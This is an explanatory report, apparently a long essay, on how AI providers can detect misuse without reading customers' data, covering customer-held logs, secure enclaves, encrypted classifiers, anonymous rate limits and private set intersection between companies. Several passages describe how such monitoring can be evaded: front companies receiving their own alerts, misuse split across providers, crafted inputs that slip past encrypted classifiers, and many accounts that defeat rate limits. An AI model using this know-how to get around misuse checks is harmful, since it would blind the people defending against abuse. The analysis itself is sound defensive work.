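A second automated check could eliminate much of the reading. If it kept 90% of the true alerts and dismissed 99% of the false ones, 81 true alerts and about 100 false ones would remain, which is a manageable number. This assumes that the second check does not repeat the first one's mistakes, but it probably would repeat some, because the consultant's work looks like an attack and the contract that makes it legitimate appears nowhere in the conversation.

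Because the bank knows about the contract, its analyst can close in a minute a case that a reviewer at Anthropic or OpenAI might never resolve. This is the best argument for sending alerts to customers, and it has little to do with privacy. Anthropic said that customers in regulated industries asked to receive the alerts because their own staff already had the training and clearance to look at the material.

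But dividing the alerts among customers leaves each customer with little experience of reading them. If those 10,000 alerts were spread evenly over 1,000 customers, each would get ten. At most 90 customers would receive any of the 90 true alerts, so at least 910 would see only false alarms. Their staff might well start closing alerts without much thought. A central team would see all 90 true cases and could learn what they had in common.

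Regulated firms also now have to staff the alert queue themselves, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, made a similar point about OpenAI's preview in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), saying that ZDR moves the burden of investigation without removing it. A large bank already has people who do this work, but a ten-person company that builds an app on Claude may not.

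The detector is also harder to improve because Anthropic does not train its models or classifiers on the stored data, a promise that customers wanted. When an analyst works out why an alert was wrong, the detector will keep making the same mistake unless the customer chooses to tell Anthropic about it.

### An honest customer with a stolen key

The designs work best when the customer is honest and somebody else is abusing its account. Anthropic says that some of the misuse it saw in the months before September involved stolen enterprise credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. For example, a bank might use an API key to summarise loan contracts every weekday for months. If someone then uses that key on a Sunday night to ask about another company's network equipment, the questions are out of place given the key's history, even though any network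 engineer could ask them.

ZDR alone would leave no history to compare them with. With EFS, that history exists, the software looks for stolen credentials, and the alert goes to people who want to stop the thief. They can also check the alert against the bank's login and network records, which a provider does not have.

OpenAI's design should also catch this if the questions are suspicious enough for a classifier to refer them, or if sampling picks up the change. Its advantage is that OpenAI learns of the problem at the same time as the bank. If nobody at the bank reads alerts until Monday, OpenAI can still decide whether a severe signal justifies suspending the key. Under EFS, as Anthropic announced it, the flags go to the customer and "their people take it from there". Automated blocking of individual requests continues, but the thief can otherwise keep using the key until someone at the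 bank reads the alerts.

If the thief had broken into the bank's cloud account as well as stealing the key, he might be able to delete the logs or read the alerts about himself, depending on how the bank had set its permissions. A copy of the logs at the provider would be safe from that, but it would give other thieves a second place to look for the bank's data.

### A dishonest customer

A small security consultancy could be a front for an extortion gang. As the customer under EFS, it would own the storage, control the keys and receive the alerts. A warning that someone appears to be preparing an extortion campaign would therefore go to the gang, which could vary its methods until the warnings stopped. Nobody outside the gang would know unless Anthropic also receives some signal, which its announcement does not mention.

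OpenAI would at least receive the category and severity. It should not ban a customer over one alert if 99 in 100 are false. A gang would probably set off many severe alerts, but so would a genuine penetration-testing firm. Both could appeal, and each would choose which conversations to show. OpenAI's index should reveal that other records exist, and missing records would be suspicious, but the index does not contain the text. If the gang deletes its storage or withdraws its key, OpenAI can stop serving the gang but can't recover what it wrote.

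OpenAI applies Safety Retention to a customer it no longer trusts, and from then on OpenAI staff can read flagged content. The written notice to the customer is fair to an honest firm, which needs to know that its clients' data is no longer private. The gang would read the same notice and leave. Ending its use of the account has some value, but OpenAI may never find out who the victims were.

Anthropic needed stored conversations for its ten-day investigation of the September 2025 espionage campaign. If the attackers had worked through their own company with EFS, those conversations would have been in the attackers' storage, under their keys.

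In practice, the main defence against a front company is the approval process. Both providers restrict these arrangements to eligible customers, and an extortion gang will find it harder to pass for a hospital or a large bank than to open an ordinary account, where the provider keeps the logs. Approval is less useful against a real company with mixed motives. Several customers that welcomed EFS sell tools built on Claude to other businesses. Such a company might receive an alert about its largest client, and only its own staff would decide whether to follow it up.

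### One actor behind several customers

Now suppose the person misusing the model uses products from three different customers, all running on that model. He plans an intrusion with a coding tool, asks about the target's suppliers in a research app, and writes the deceptive emails through a marketing service. Each customer is honest but holds only a third of the evidence, which looks like ordinary business.

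OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want to detect activity coordinated across accounts. That could mean several accounts within one customer, which both designs can handle because that customer's records are all in one place. Neither announcement describes comparing the contents of different customers' storage. The provider's software could do this in principle, because it reads every customer's storage. But it would have to extract something from each store, such as a summary or a numerical representation of each request, and combine the results somewhere. That would amount to a new central record of customers' activity, and customers had rejected the June rule because they didn't want such a record.

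Comparing only the safety signals would be more private but much less useful. Three moderate cyber alerts from three customers in the same week mean very little among 10,000 false alerts. The pseudonyms that customers attach to requests might link the three if the man used the same email address everywhere and all three customers hashed it in the same way, but he could avoid this by using a different address for each.

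The cloud companies divide the evidence further. Pogorelec reports that for Claude on Amazon Bedrock and on Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stays within its environment. If the coding tool used Bedrock, the research app used Google's cloud and the marketing service bought directly from Anthropic, three companies would be monitoring the same model, and none of them would have the text from the other two. EFS did not create this gap, since the retained data also stayed with the cloud company under the June rule, but it does split each cloud company's share further by customer.

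For this kind of misuse, customer-held logs are not much better than no logs until somebody has a suspect. But if the police or one of the customers identified the man within 30 days, the other two could search their own records for him and find text that ordinary ZDR would not have kept. OpenAI's system might have less of this text, because it stores only flagged and sampled exchanges.

The same is true of novel misuse. When a provider learns of a new kind of fraud, it can write a detector and run it over the logs its customers still have. But someone has to notice the fraud first, and nobody at the provider is reading the unusual cases that might reveal it. An alert that contains only a category can't describe misuse that doesn't have a category yet. The customer's analyst can read the text, but will see only one strange incident where a central reviewer might have seen forty across many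 customers.

### Software that reads what staff cannot

The main objection to both systems is that the provider's software can still read text hidden from its employees. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, software written by the provider has to unlock and read the data, wherever it is. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic's technical staff described the monitoring as "done via automated systems we provide to you".

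This is correct, though it applies to ordinary ZDR as well. A model can't answer a question without processing it, and both companies were already running classifiers on ZDR traffic. But the software can now also examine past traffic. A program with access to a month of a law firm's questions could search them for anything, such as the name of a company that is about to be sold. Whoever writes the program decides what it searches for and what it reports.

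The providers' replies concern what people can obtain. OpenAI says that its staff have no copy of the customer's keys and learn only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic restricts access on its side to automated safety monitoring, and its customers set the access policies and keep an audit log. The log protects against some abuses. For example, the customer could see if the monitoring software suddenly read a year's worth of files instead of a rolling window. But the log cannot show what the software did with the text after reading it, so the customer still has to trust the provider that only an alert comes out.

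In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that encryption and attestation can give stronger guarantees than a policy can. Attestation lets an outsider check what program is running. The talk also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult for misuse detection because the detector has to change as attackers change their methods, and a customer's check of one version doesn't cover the next.

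Customers also do not know exactly what will trigger an alert. By early September, neither company had published its specific criteria for a cyberattack or for unsafe use. They have a reason to keep some of the criteria secret, because a precise list would help attackers avoid detection. But without one, a customer cannot tell whether a detector has been broadened from weapons and hacking to something the customer's lawyers would object to.

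Neither company has said whether someone suing the provider could demand customer-held logs from the customer. In the *New York Times* copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said that ZDR customers were unaffected because it had never had their data. Customer-held logs, however, exist for 30 days, and OpenAI has an index to them.

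Gogia thinks the architecture is entirely feasible and that verification is the hard part. As of early September, neither company had published an independent audit of its design. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The evaluation could include Private Safety Processing, but to settle the objection, the assessors would have to examine the program that reads the customers' logs and everything that leaves it.

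## Checking prompts that the provider cannot read

With customer-held logs, the provider's software can still read the text, and the customer keeps a copy. A few companies have built AI services in which, they say, only the user can read the text, even while a request is running. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for its devices. Meta's Private Processing summarises and drafts WhatsApp messages without showing them to Meta. Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, applies the same idea on Google's own chips. All three run the model inside secure enclaves.

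The first uses were modest, such as summarising a family's messages, and of little use to criminals. But in May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, a full chatbot that runs on Private Processing and saves no conversations. The same year, Apple extended its system to harder tasks, including agents that use tools. Providers elsewhere monitor these kinds of services for misuse by reading what people ask.

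### From phone to enclave and back

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper that the company last updated in October 2026, describes how a request travels:

1. The phone gets an anonymous credential, a token showing that a request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app without showing whose.
2. It contacts Meta through a relay run by another company, currently Fastly, which removes the phone's network address. Meta's gateway checks the token and picks an enclave without knowing who is asking.
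3. The phone sends a random number. The enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys, and its AMD processor signs an attestation covering the software it has loaded, the random number and the enclave's public key.
4. The phone checks that the signature traces back to an AMD key stored in the app, and that the random number and the public key match. It also checks that the software's digests appear in a log kept by Cloudflare and that Meta has not withdrawn them. If anything is wrong, it sends no messages.
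5. The phone encrypts the messages so that only this enclave can decrypt them. The enclave runs the model, encrypts the answer, sends it back and keeps nothing.

The random number stops Meta from replaying an old attestation after changing the software. If the attestation didn't include the public key, Meta could forward a genuine one from a real enclave, give the phone Meta's own key, and read everything the phone sent.

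### Where a check could sit

A classifier on the phone could check the text before it is encrypted, but a determined user can tamper with a phone. A classifier inside the enclave can check the request before it reaches the model, or the answer before it leaves the enclave. WhatsApp's system probably checks both. Meta says that some of the models in its enclaves may classify their inputs, and NCC Group (2025), a security company that reviewed the message-summary feature, listed an "Output Guard" model among the parts it examined.

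Meta has designed the system so that the company does not learn the classifiers' results. The system also hides how much data passes to and from the classifiers, since the size of a reply might reveal the result. A classifier could therefore block a request, but it can't report the user who sent it.

Meta says little about what its classifiers look for. Its list of enclave components includes "thresholds for integrity checks" and an "integrity database". Meta generally uses "integrity" for its work against harmful content and fake accounts, so these may well be misuse checks. Outside researchers can inspect the programs in the enclave, but Meta keeps the models and their instructions private. Researchers could therefore verify that a classifier's verdict cannot leave the enclave and still not know what the classifier blocks.

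Apple has been clearer about privacy than about misuse. Its *Private Cloud Compute* requires that personal data never be available to Apple staff, "not even during active processing". Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, which announced the move to harder tasks, does not mention misuse.

Some text does leave Meta's enclaves. When the chatbot needs current information, it sends a search query of up to 100 characters to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search engine. It can send five queries per prompt, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* (2026). Meta could screen these queries and might notice a search for a supplier of explosives. But the queries don't include the user's name, so Meta could only refuse the search.

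The enclave processes each request separately, and the phone resends the earlier part of the conversation each time. A classifier can therefore check a whole conversation, but it can't link one conversation to another.

An enclave could instead keep an encrypted record for each user, perhaps only the ones and zeros that the Magnet detector uses, and open it only for the classifier. Meta keeps nothing so that an attacker who breaks in finds no past requests to steal. A record that helped detect misuse would weaken that protection.

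### Trust in the chip

Enclaves are practical because they slow models down only a little. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) compares two models with and without the protection. With it, the throughput of the smaller model, Mistral-7B, fell 15%, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens a second across all requests, and users waited 22% longer for the first token. The larger model's throughput fell 17%, and its users waited 28% longer for the first token.

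In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) reduced the performance loss on newer NVIDIA chips to between 1% and 3%. With standard software, the loss was 30% to 40%, largely because each instruction to the GPU took about 12 millionths of a second longer, and a model needs many instructions for each token. Sending the instructions as one batch removed most of the delay. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured how much the protection reduces performance but did not test whether it works.

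Meta acknowledges several weaknesses in the hardware. AMD does not promise protection against some side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as the timing of memory access. The NVIDIA H100 chips that Meta uses do not encrypt their own memory or the links between them, so Meta relies partly on the chips' packaging and speed to make the memory and links hard to tap.

In autumn 2025 university researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could place a cheap device between the processor and its memory to record the encrypted traffic or interfere with it. The chips always encrypted the same data at the same address the same way, so repeated patterns revealed secrets. Some of the attacks recovered the keys that sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can make an ordinary computer pass for a secure enclave, and a phone would then encrypt its messages to a machine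 whose operator could read them.

Intel and AMD replied that these products were not designed to stop physical attacks. Researchers often exclude such attacks too. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, leave physical and side-channel attacks out of their analysis and call this standard practice. The exclusion may be reasonable for a company worried about hackers breaking in over the internet, but it is a serious gap for users who want protection from the operator, because the operator has physical access to the machines.

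Meta publishes the identities of the processors it has authorised, which should make a key stolen from someone else's server useless. On Google's cloud, Apple keeps a permanent record of all the hardware in its system. Where a compromised part could leak users' data, Apple requires attestations that rest on chips from at least two independent makers, so an attacker would have to defeat both.

### Computing on text that stays hidden

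With homomorphic encryption, the user does not have to trust the chip with the text. The user's device encrypts the prompt, the server adds and multiplies the encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and only the device can decrypt the result. A language model also needs operations such as division, so engineers approximate those with polynomials, which use only addition and multiplication. After a limited number of multiplications, the server has to refresh an encrypted number in a slow step called bootstrapping.

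Researchers have made processing encrypted prompts much faster, but it is still very slow. Themis, an open-source system (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), needed 366 seconds to process a 128-token prompt with a small open model on one H100. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for a similar task on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

These times cover only reading the prompt. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model took about 97 seconds to write each token of an answer on an older chip, the A100. In the enclave test, Mistral-7B, which is about the same size, wrote 25 tokens a second for each request, roughly 2,400 times as fast, partly because it ran on a better chip.

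Secret sharing is faster but requires two servers that do not cooperate to uncover the data. Suppose the user's number is 4 and the servers keep only the last two digits of each result, as in the earlier sum. The device sends 61 to one server and 43 to the other. To multiply the hidden number by 3, each server multiplies its own piece, without exchanging anything with the other. The results are 183 and 129, which are cut to 83 and 29. These add up to 112, which is cut to 12, the correct answer.

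A question such as "is the number below 5?" is harder, because neither piece contains the answer. In *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), the servers add a random mask *r* to the hidden number *x* and reveal only the sum. If *x* is 4 and *r* is 70, both servers see 74. Keys prepared in advance let each server turn 74 into a piece of the yes-or-no answer without learning *r* or *x*. Each key works only once, and a model needs an enormous number of them.

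| Source | Protection | Task | Time per token | Data per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Enclave, one H100 | Mistral-7B writes an answer | 0.04 s | Ordinary encrypted traffic |
| Ma and colleagues | Two servers | BERT-base reads 128 tokens | 0.009 s | 7 MB sent by each server, 107 MB of keys |
| Ma and colleagues | Two servers | Llama-3.1-8B reads 64 tokens | 0.17 s | 2.5 GB of keys |
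| You and colleagues | Homomorphic, one H100 | BERT-base reads 128 tokens | 0.12 s | Encrypted input and result |
| You and colleagues | Homomorphic, one H100 | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | 0.74 s | Encrypted input and result |
| Fan and colleagues | Homomorphic, one H100 | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | 2.9 s | Encrypted input and result |
| Yu and colleagues | Homomorphic, one A100 | Llama-3-8B writes an answer | 97 s | Encrypted input and result |

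The two-server times may be longer in practice. The servers should belong to different organisations, because one company running both could combine the pieces. Their machines may therefore be far apart. Ma and colleagues took 1.15 seconds to run BERT-base on 128 tokens, but estimated 9.9 seconds over a long-distance connection. Whoever prepares the keys also has to keep the masks secret.

Most tests of encrypted inference stop at models about the size of BERT, according to the survey *From Models to Services* (2026). BERT is an older language model, tiny by current standards, but a misuse check may not need a bigger one because it only has to process the text once and produce a label. Even so, checking 10 million requests of 128 tokens a day with homomorphic encryption would keep about 1,700 H100s running around the clock. The two-server method would need far fewer chips but about 137 million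 gigabytes of new keys every day. Longer prompts, such as the many thousands of tokens people send to coding agents, would also increase its traffic disproportionately, since four times as many tokens require seven times as much data.

With homomorphic encryption, only the user's key can decrypt the verdict, so the provider would have to rely on the user, who may be the one misusing the model, to report it. If the model also writes its answer under encryption, the server could instead multiply the answer by the encrypted verdict, which is 1 for acceptable and 0 for harmful. A misuser would then get a blank answer, and the provider would learn nothing. With two servers, they could agree to reveal only the verdict to the provider.

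A dishonest user might also cheat the check. In Fan and colleagues' system, the user's device converts the words into numbers before encrypting them. An altered app could send numbers that correspond to no real words and are chosen to get past the classifier. Research has focused mainly on protecting honest users from a server operator who tries to read their data, and much less on users who attack a misuse check.

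Ma and colleagues acknowledge that private inference "may complicate monitoring and abuse prevention". They suggest controlling who has access, limiting how often people can use the model, and auditing outputs when a service deliberately reveals them. Such audits would suit a bank that uses a hidden model to approve payments, because the bank sees each decision, but in a private chatbot only the user sees the answer.

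### A classifier that nobody can correct

Suppose a classifier inside an enclave refuses 10,000 harmless requests a day. In an ordinary service, staff could read a sample of the refused requests and discover, say, that many came from nurses asking about overdoses. With the enclave, nobody can read the refused requests or search the allowed ones for those the classifier should have stopped.

Testing the classifier beforehand helps only as long as real requests resemble the test requests. If people find a new way to phrase requests for malware, the classifier may miss most of them while its test score stays the same. Attackers have better information than the operator because they can see which requests get refused.

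Investigation is just as difficult, because the operator has no old conversations to search if police link a crime to one of these services. According to Apple's design notes, quoted by Gruber (2024), Apple does not allow personal data to be logged even to fix faults, and its servers have no remote shell, the usual tool for examining a running machine. Meta can export error messages from its enclaves, but only in forms it has approved in advance as containing no private data.

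The operator can still replace the classifier. Meta updates the basic software in its enclaves every week, and can load a new model once it has logged the model's digest. Knowing what to change is harder, because a classifier normally improves when staff label its mistakes and train the next version on them. *PCC* (2024), a review of Apple's design by the security company Trail of Bits, pointed out that training would mean keeping users' data, which conflicts with leaving no trace of it.

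*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega et al., 2024) applies a stricter test. End-to-end encryption means that only the sender and intended recipients can read a message. The paper argues that it must also prevent outsiders from learning anything derived from the message, even whether it contains a particular word. By that definition, training a shared model on the messages is incompatible with end-to-end encryption, and so is sending the operator a safety signal such as "weapons, severe".

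Meta says Private Processing should preserve the same level of privacy as end-to-end encryption, which is probably why Meta hides the classifier's output from itself. A company that promised less privacy could let the enclave send out a category and a severity, as OpenAI's system does. It would then notice a sudden increase in flags, though it still could not tell whether they were right.

A fixed classifier is most useful against dangers that experts already understand well. Requests for help making a known nerve agent will look much the same next year, and specialists can write test questions without reading anyone's chats. The classifier is least useful against a new kind of fraud, because nobody sees the first cases and so nobody knows it needs to change.

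### Substitutes for reading

One remedy is to let users appeal a refusal by sending the refused request to the company. WhatsApp already lets users turn on reports, stored on the phone, that include the messages they sent to the enclave and details of the software that handled them. The company could learn from appeals that its classifier was refusing nurses' requests. But users rarely report requests that were wrongly allowed, so appeals can lead the company to make the classifier less strict without showing where it is too lenient.

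A company could also ask volunteers to share conversations. If 10 million conversations included 100 malicious ones and 1% of users agreed to share, the company would expect to collect one malicious conversation among 100,000, assuming that misusers agreed as often as everyone else, which they surely would not. A WhatsApp conversation also includes messages from people who have not agreed to share them. Knodel and colleagues list consent within groups among the problems that such a scheme would have to solve.

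Synthetic examples don't require users' consent. Specialists or other models can write thousands of harmful requests in different styles and languages, along with harmless ones that resemble them. This should work well for known dangers, but the examples can cover only what somebody thought to ask for. A company can also train a classifier on traffic it is allowed to read. Meta, for example, could use its normal AI chats and then install the classifier in the enclave, although people who choose an incognito mode may well ask different things.

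Rate limits do not require anyone to understand the content. They can also work without identifying users if the service issues anonymous tokens, such as those of Privacy Pass. According to Cryptography Engineering's *Anonymous credentials*, Privacy Pass is the most widely used standard of its kind, and Apple, Google and Cloudflare all have versions of it.

One common method is a blind signature. The company publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret (real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long). All results are remainders after division by 33. The phone picks a token, 4, and a random number, 2, and sends 4 × 2³ = 32. The company signs this by raising it to the seventh power, which again gives 32. The phone divides by its random number and gets 16, a valid signature on 4. To check it, the company calculates 16³ = 4,096, whose remainder is 4. The company then knows it issued the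 token, but it saw only 32 when signing, so it cannot tell who received the token. It records each used token to prevent anyone from using it twice.

Such limits slow down attackers who try many versions of a prompt. With 20 tokens a day, an attacker with one account would need 25 days to make the 500 attempts in the earlier jailbreaking example. An attacker with 25 accounts could make them in one day, and the anonymity that protects ordinary users would keep the company from noticing that the accounts were working together.

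The company also can't revoke a user's tokens for misuse if it learns neither the verdict nor the user's identity. An enclave could issue a new token after each acceptable request and withhold it after a harmful one, so that repeated misuse would lock the user out. But if the user then asked the company for more tokens earlier than usual, the company could guess that some of their requests had been judged harmful.

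These measures don't settle what to do after a serious incident. In the OpenAI talk at USENIX Security 2026, Tetali argues for strong safeguards "without making routine human access the default". That wording allows for exceptional access, which Apple's rules do not. Exceptional access requires a stored conversation and a key that somebody can use, so the company can no longer promise that only the user will ever read the conversation. Tetali lists where to place such trust boundaries as one of the field's open challenges, and says that OpenAI wants to work with other researchers on common standards.

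## Matching suspicious accounts between AI companies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying its models through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges through fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. AI companies routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid outsiders to do it, and the company doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

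Much of the evidence came from outside the text of the prompts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. In some cases, other companies confirmed the findings because they had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Investigators apparently matched suspects between companies only once Anthropic already had a case, though matching would be more useful earlier.

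### What the companies share

Anthropic said in February that it was sharing "technical indicators" with other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities. In April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation. The forum is an industry nonprofit whose other members are Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

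Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*, the agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, including suspected attackers and technical signs of an attack; and dangerous capabilities. A year later, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, among other things.

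These descriptions omit most of what an outsider would need to judge the arrangement, including whether members exchange email addresses, card details or prompts, how many accounts are involved, how long a recipient keeps the data, and what the recipient does when it recognises an account. The Forum mentions "legal and technical infrastructure" for confidential exchange, but not private set intersection (PSI) or any other form of secure computation.

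Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites a think tank, the Center for a New American Security, on what would be useful to share: account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. It also notes that SpaceX's AI business and all the smaller developers are outside the Forum. The Forum has said it intends to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Until it does, a banned user can move to a company outside the Forum with no chance of a match.

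### Antitrust law

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and matching accounts could conflict with it in two ways. Matching could show a company who its rivals' customers are or how much each one uses a service, which is valuable competitive information. And if several companies agree to drop any customer that one of them has dropped, the agreement may look like a boycott.

In testimony quoted by Just Security, Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, said members took "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. This is compatible with Bloomberg's report if the companies are pooling evidence but not planning a joint response. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), prepared for a House hearing in June, he asked for clear guidance on what companies may share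 under antitrust and export control law.

The existing antitrust guidance is old or incomplete. In 2014, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) notes that the statement excluded information that could reveal business details or affect prices, and that sharing information about distillation might involve a lot of user data. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. They were working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

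In 2015, Congress gave companies firmer protection for sharing information about cyber threats. That protection now depends on a stopgap that lasts until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Just Security argues that the law, even if renewed, covers traditional cybersecurity and not the newer risks from AI models.

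A July 2026 U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would fill part of the gap. It would protect companies that exchange information about certain AI risks in good faith, provided they had almost no other purpose. A company relying on this defence would have to prove its purpose, and a recipient would need internal controls to prevent the information from being used for anything else. The bill would not protect boycotts or exchanges of prices and costs.

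The bill covers distillation by companies controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea when it seriously threatens national security. It also covers help with weapons of mass destruction and offensive cyber weapons, along with several dangers from AI systems themselves. A gang running romance scams through three chatbots does not obviously fit any of these categories, although matching accounts might well be the best way to find it.

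Another part of the bill would let companies agree to delay releasing models, and most of the political opposition concerns such delays. In September, Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation while seeking exemptions that would let them limit development together. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts in November about coordinated slowdowns. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. Neither objection has much to do with comparing lists of banned accounts, but the dispute over delays could hold up that sharing if Congress considers the two issues together.

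It is hard to tell how much of the caution comes from the law. Just Security acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also play a part. Its authors advised the bill's sponsors, so they have an interest in presenting the law as the main obstacle. A company might also welcome a legal reason not to help its competitors.

### Privacy law

Privacy law would apply even if Congress removed the antitrust problem, and the bill contains no privacy provisions. In the European Union, a hashed email address generally remains personal data for a company that can link it back to a customer, so the company needs a legal ground to compare it with anyone else's list. Preventing fraud can be one, but the company has to weigh it against the interests of the people on the list, many of whom may have done nothing wrong. EU law also restricts what private companies may do with data about criminal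 offences, which could include a list of suspected hackers.

In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data under a pseudonym is not automatically personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone from it. The ruling may help a company that receives only scrambled entries, but it helps less after a match, because a match is meant to point to a customer the company knows.

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act treats what people write differently from records about their accounts. A company covered by the act may generally give account records to another private company, but needs an exception, such as protecting its own service, before it can disclose messages. It is less clear whether the act covers AI chatbots. If it does, companies would find a comparison of payment cards easier to justify than a comparison of prompts. (Demands from governments, including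 court-ordered intersections, follow other rules.)

### Comparing lists without exchanging them

PSI could reduce both legal problems, because each company would learn which accounts the lists share without receiving the rest of the other's list. One of the simplest versions uses the mathematics of Diffie–Hellman, a 1976 method for agreeing on a secret key over a public channel. It relies on the fact that raising a number to one power and then another gives the same result in either order: (*x*ᵃ)ᵇ = (*x*ᵇ)ᵃ.

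Suppose that companies A and B each have two suspicious accounts, and that all results are remainders after division by 23.

1. Both companies put their email addresses into the same format and turn each address into a number with the same hash function. A gets 4 and 9. B gets 4 and 13.
2. Each company chooses a secret exponent. A chooses 3 and B chooses 7.
3. A raises its numbers to the power 3 and sends B the results, 18 and 16. B raises its numbers to the power 7 and sends A 8 and 9.
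4. Each company raises the numbers it has received to its own secret exponent and sends them back in the same order.
5. Both companies compare the two finished lists.

| | A's 4 | A's 9 | B's 4 | B's 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the owner's exponent | 18 | 16 | 8 | 9 |
| After both exponents | 6 | 18 | 6 | 16 |

The number 6 appears on both finished lists. A knows that its first entry came back as 6, so it can look up the address that it hashed to 4. B can do the same. A also learns that B has one more entry, but the 16 does not tell it which address that is. (Other numbers recur in the table only because the modulus is so small.)

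To uncover B's other entry, A would need B's exponent. A could find the exponent, 7, in this example by trying every possibility, but real systems use groups with around 10⁷⁷ elements. Their security depends on the assumptions that nobody can feasibly work out the exponent and that nobody without it can tell the scrambled entries from random numbers. A large enough quantum computer would break both assumptions.

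Recent news has raised questions about assumptions of this kind. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic published a joint statement with OpenAI reporting that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" (Anthropic, 2026). According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. The statement does not name Diffie–Hellman or any other algorithm or assumption, so it does not show whether this form of PSI is affected.

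A later break would also expose past comparisons. If A had kept B's scrambled list and later recovered the exponent, it could undo the scrambling and test guesses against the hashes. Companies that expect their lists to stay sensitive for years would do better with a version of PSI designed to resist quantum computers.

### Counts, sums and labels

A small change limits what the companies learn to the number of accounts they share. B shuffles A's numbers before sending them back, so A receives 18 and 6 without knowing which belongs to which account. A can still see that one of the two matches. Shuffling adds almost no work, and two companies could use this version to check whether their lists overlap enough to justify asking their lawyers about anything more.

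They can also learn the sum of a number across matching entries. B attaches a number to each of its entries, such as how many requests the account sent, encrypted so that A can add the numbers without reading them. A adds those attached to matching entries, and B decrypts the total. The companies might learn that the accounts they share sent B three million requests, which would show the scale of a campaign. With a single match, the total is that account's number, so the companies should agree not to release a total for fewer than, say, 20 matches.

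Google has used the double scrambling from the example in advertising. *On Deploying Secure Computing* (Ion et al., 2019) describes a system that lets Google and an advertiser measure how much people spent after seeing an ad, without exchanging their records of individuals. Google chose this method over newer ones because the amount of data sent mattered more to it than the amount of computing.

A label is probably the most useful addition for investigating accounts. B locks a short label for each account, such as "stolen card" or "cyber, high", with a key made from that account's number and B's secret exponent. In the example, the key for the shared account is 8, the remainder of 4⁷. A can obtain keys only for accounts on its own list. To get this one, A sends 18, B returns 6, and A cancels its own exponent by raising 6 to the power 4, which gives 1,296, with a remainder of 8. A's other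 account yields a key of 4, which doesn't open any of B's labels.

Large lists are no longer much of a problem. With the Diffie–Hellman version and a million entries on each side, each company computes about two million powers. At 50 microseconds each, that takes 100 seconds on one processor core. Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016) matched lists of about that size in 3.8 seconds by replacing most of this work with faster operations, and Raghuraman and Rindal (2022) reduced the time to 0.37 seconds. Rindal and Rosulek (2017) needed 13 seconds for a version that stays secure even if one side breaks the protocol's rules.

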